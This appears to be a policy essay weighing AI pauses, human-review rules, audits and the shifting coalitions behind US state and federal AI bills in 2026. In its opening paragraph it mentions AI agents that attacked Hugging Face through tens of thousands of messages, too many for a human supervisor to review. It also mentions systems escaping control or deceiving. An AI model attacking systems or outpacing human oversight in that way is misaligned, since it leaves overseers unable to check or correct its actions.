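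California's requirement that reviewers use other evidence is better than requiring only a signature, because a reviewer who finds no support for the output has to drop it. But the same approach would do little against a takeover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and a supervisor who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 73 working days to review them. Requiring a human to be in charge would have added no safety there, and might have reassured the people who should have been worried. It wouldn't do much for the supervisor's standing either, since she would know that her presence made no difference.

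**A pause** would delay all three losses, but displacement the least. If governments stopped companies from training more powerful models, they would delay superintelligence and the loss of human status. Employers could still install existing models, which may be enough to lower many people's wages. To slow displacement, a government would have to restrict the use of AI as well as its development.

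A pause would also delay whatever good AI might do. If safe AI would prevent 1% of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, a one-year pause would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.007 percentage points. If safe AI could prevent all deaths, the threshold would be about 0.7 points. Many people who fear extinction would expect a well-used year to lower the chance by more than that, but a year in which nobody solved any safety problems might not lower it at all.

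Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by writing the pause narrowly. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins doesn't need to plan, deceive or write its own successor. Governments could leave such tools alone while limiting the most capable general systems. They would still lose the cures that only a general system could find, and no one knows how many there are.

Enforcing a pause could also threaten self-government. Inspectors would need access to data centres in many countries for years, and whoever ran the inspections would decide who could use the most powerful AI. Governments already inspect nuclear plants without becoming tyrannies, but people use AI for everyday office work, so inspectors would learn more about those people as they monitored a wider range of AI.

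### Who could support the same law

People with different fears can sign the same text. In 2023, an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports interviews with some of its early signatories about their reasons for signing, which a signature alone doesn't show. The signatories of the later Statement on Superintelligence were an even more varied group.

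The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" also had different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". A colleague who signed as @viemccoy looked forward to many artificial superintelligences, sided with those who want to end death and disease, and promised to fight a permanent pause. The newsletter post by thezvi defends the letter's vagueness because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether it was time to slow down. Soares thought the vagueness hid the danger from readers. Both may be right. Vague wording lets more people join an alliance, but they have to settle their differences as soon as someone drafts a law.

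Audits have attracted the widest support so far. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates favour outside auditing (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Large companies can afford auditors, and one national standard would suit them better than 50 state ones. Their support helps people who fear extinction, but it would probably not extend to a tax on automation, which would reduce the companies' sales.

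A federal bill shows how an alliance can break over something other than the danger itself. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft. It would have required licensed auditors to inspect the largest developers every six months and set fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These requirements are much stricter than Illinois's. In exchange, the draft would have blocked state laws on how companies develop AI for three years.

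Unions and consumer groups, including the AFL-CIO, criticised the block on state laws, while two technology industry associations supported the draft (Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The bargain offered workers little, since the draft's employment sections mainly provided for research and training, and unions often find it easier to win protections in a friendly state than in Congress. But states would have kept control of rules on how employers use AI, so a law like California's on dismissals would probably have survived. One group in the safety camp also criticised the draft, saying it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call (2026), in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

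Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. The split made the proposals easier to handle but made compromise harder. When one bill contains both audits and help for workers, people with different fears have a reason to vote for each other's section. Once the sections are separate, legislators can pass either one without the other.

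Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By December, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If the new version reassures the unions, it may lose the support of the companies and Republicans who wanted a single standard.

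An alliance could also split over which systems a law covers. The federal draft applied to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that had trained one of the most powerful models. That scope is sensible if the concern is a system that might escape control. But a small company far below the threshold could make a cheap program that does the clerk's work, and people who fear displacement have as much reason to worry about that program as about any model from OpenAI.

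People with different fears would be most divided if the safety measures worked. Suppose a government paused the most advanced AI until auditors were satisfied, and five years later they were. People who had feared only extinction would be ready to end the pause, and those hoping for cures would be impatient to. But the translator could still lose work to AI, which would now be safe enough for all her clients to use. She would have been wise to ask for a second condition for ending the pause, such as an income that no governor could halve, at the start, when the others still needed her support.
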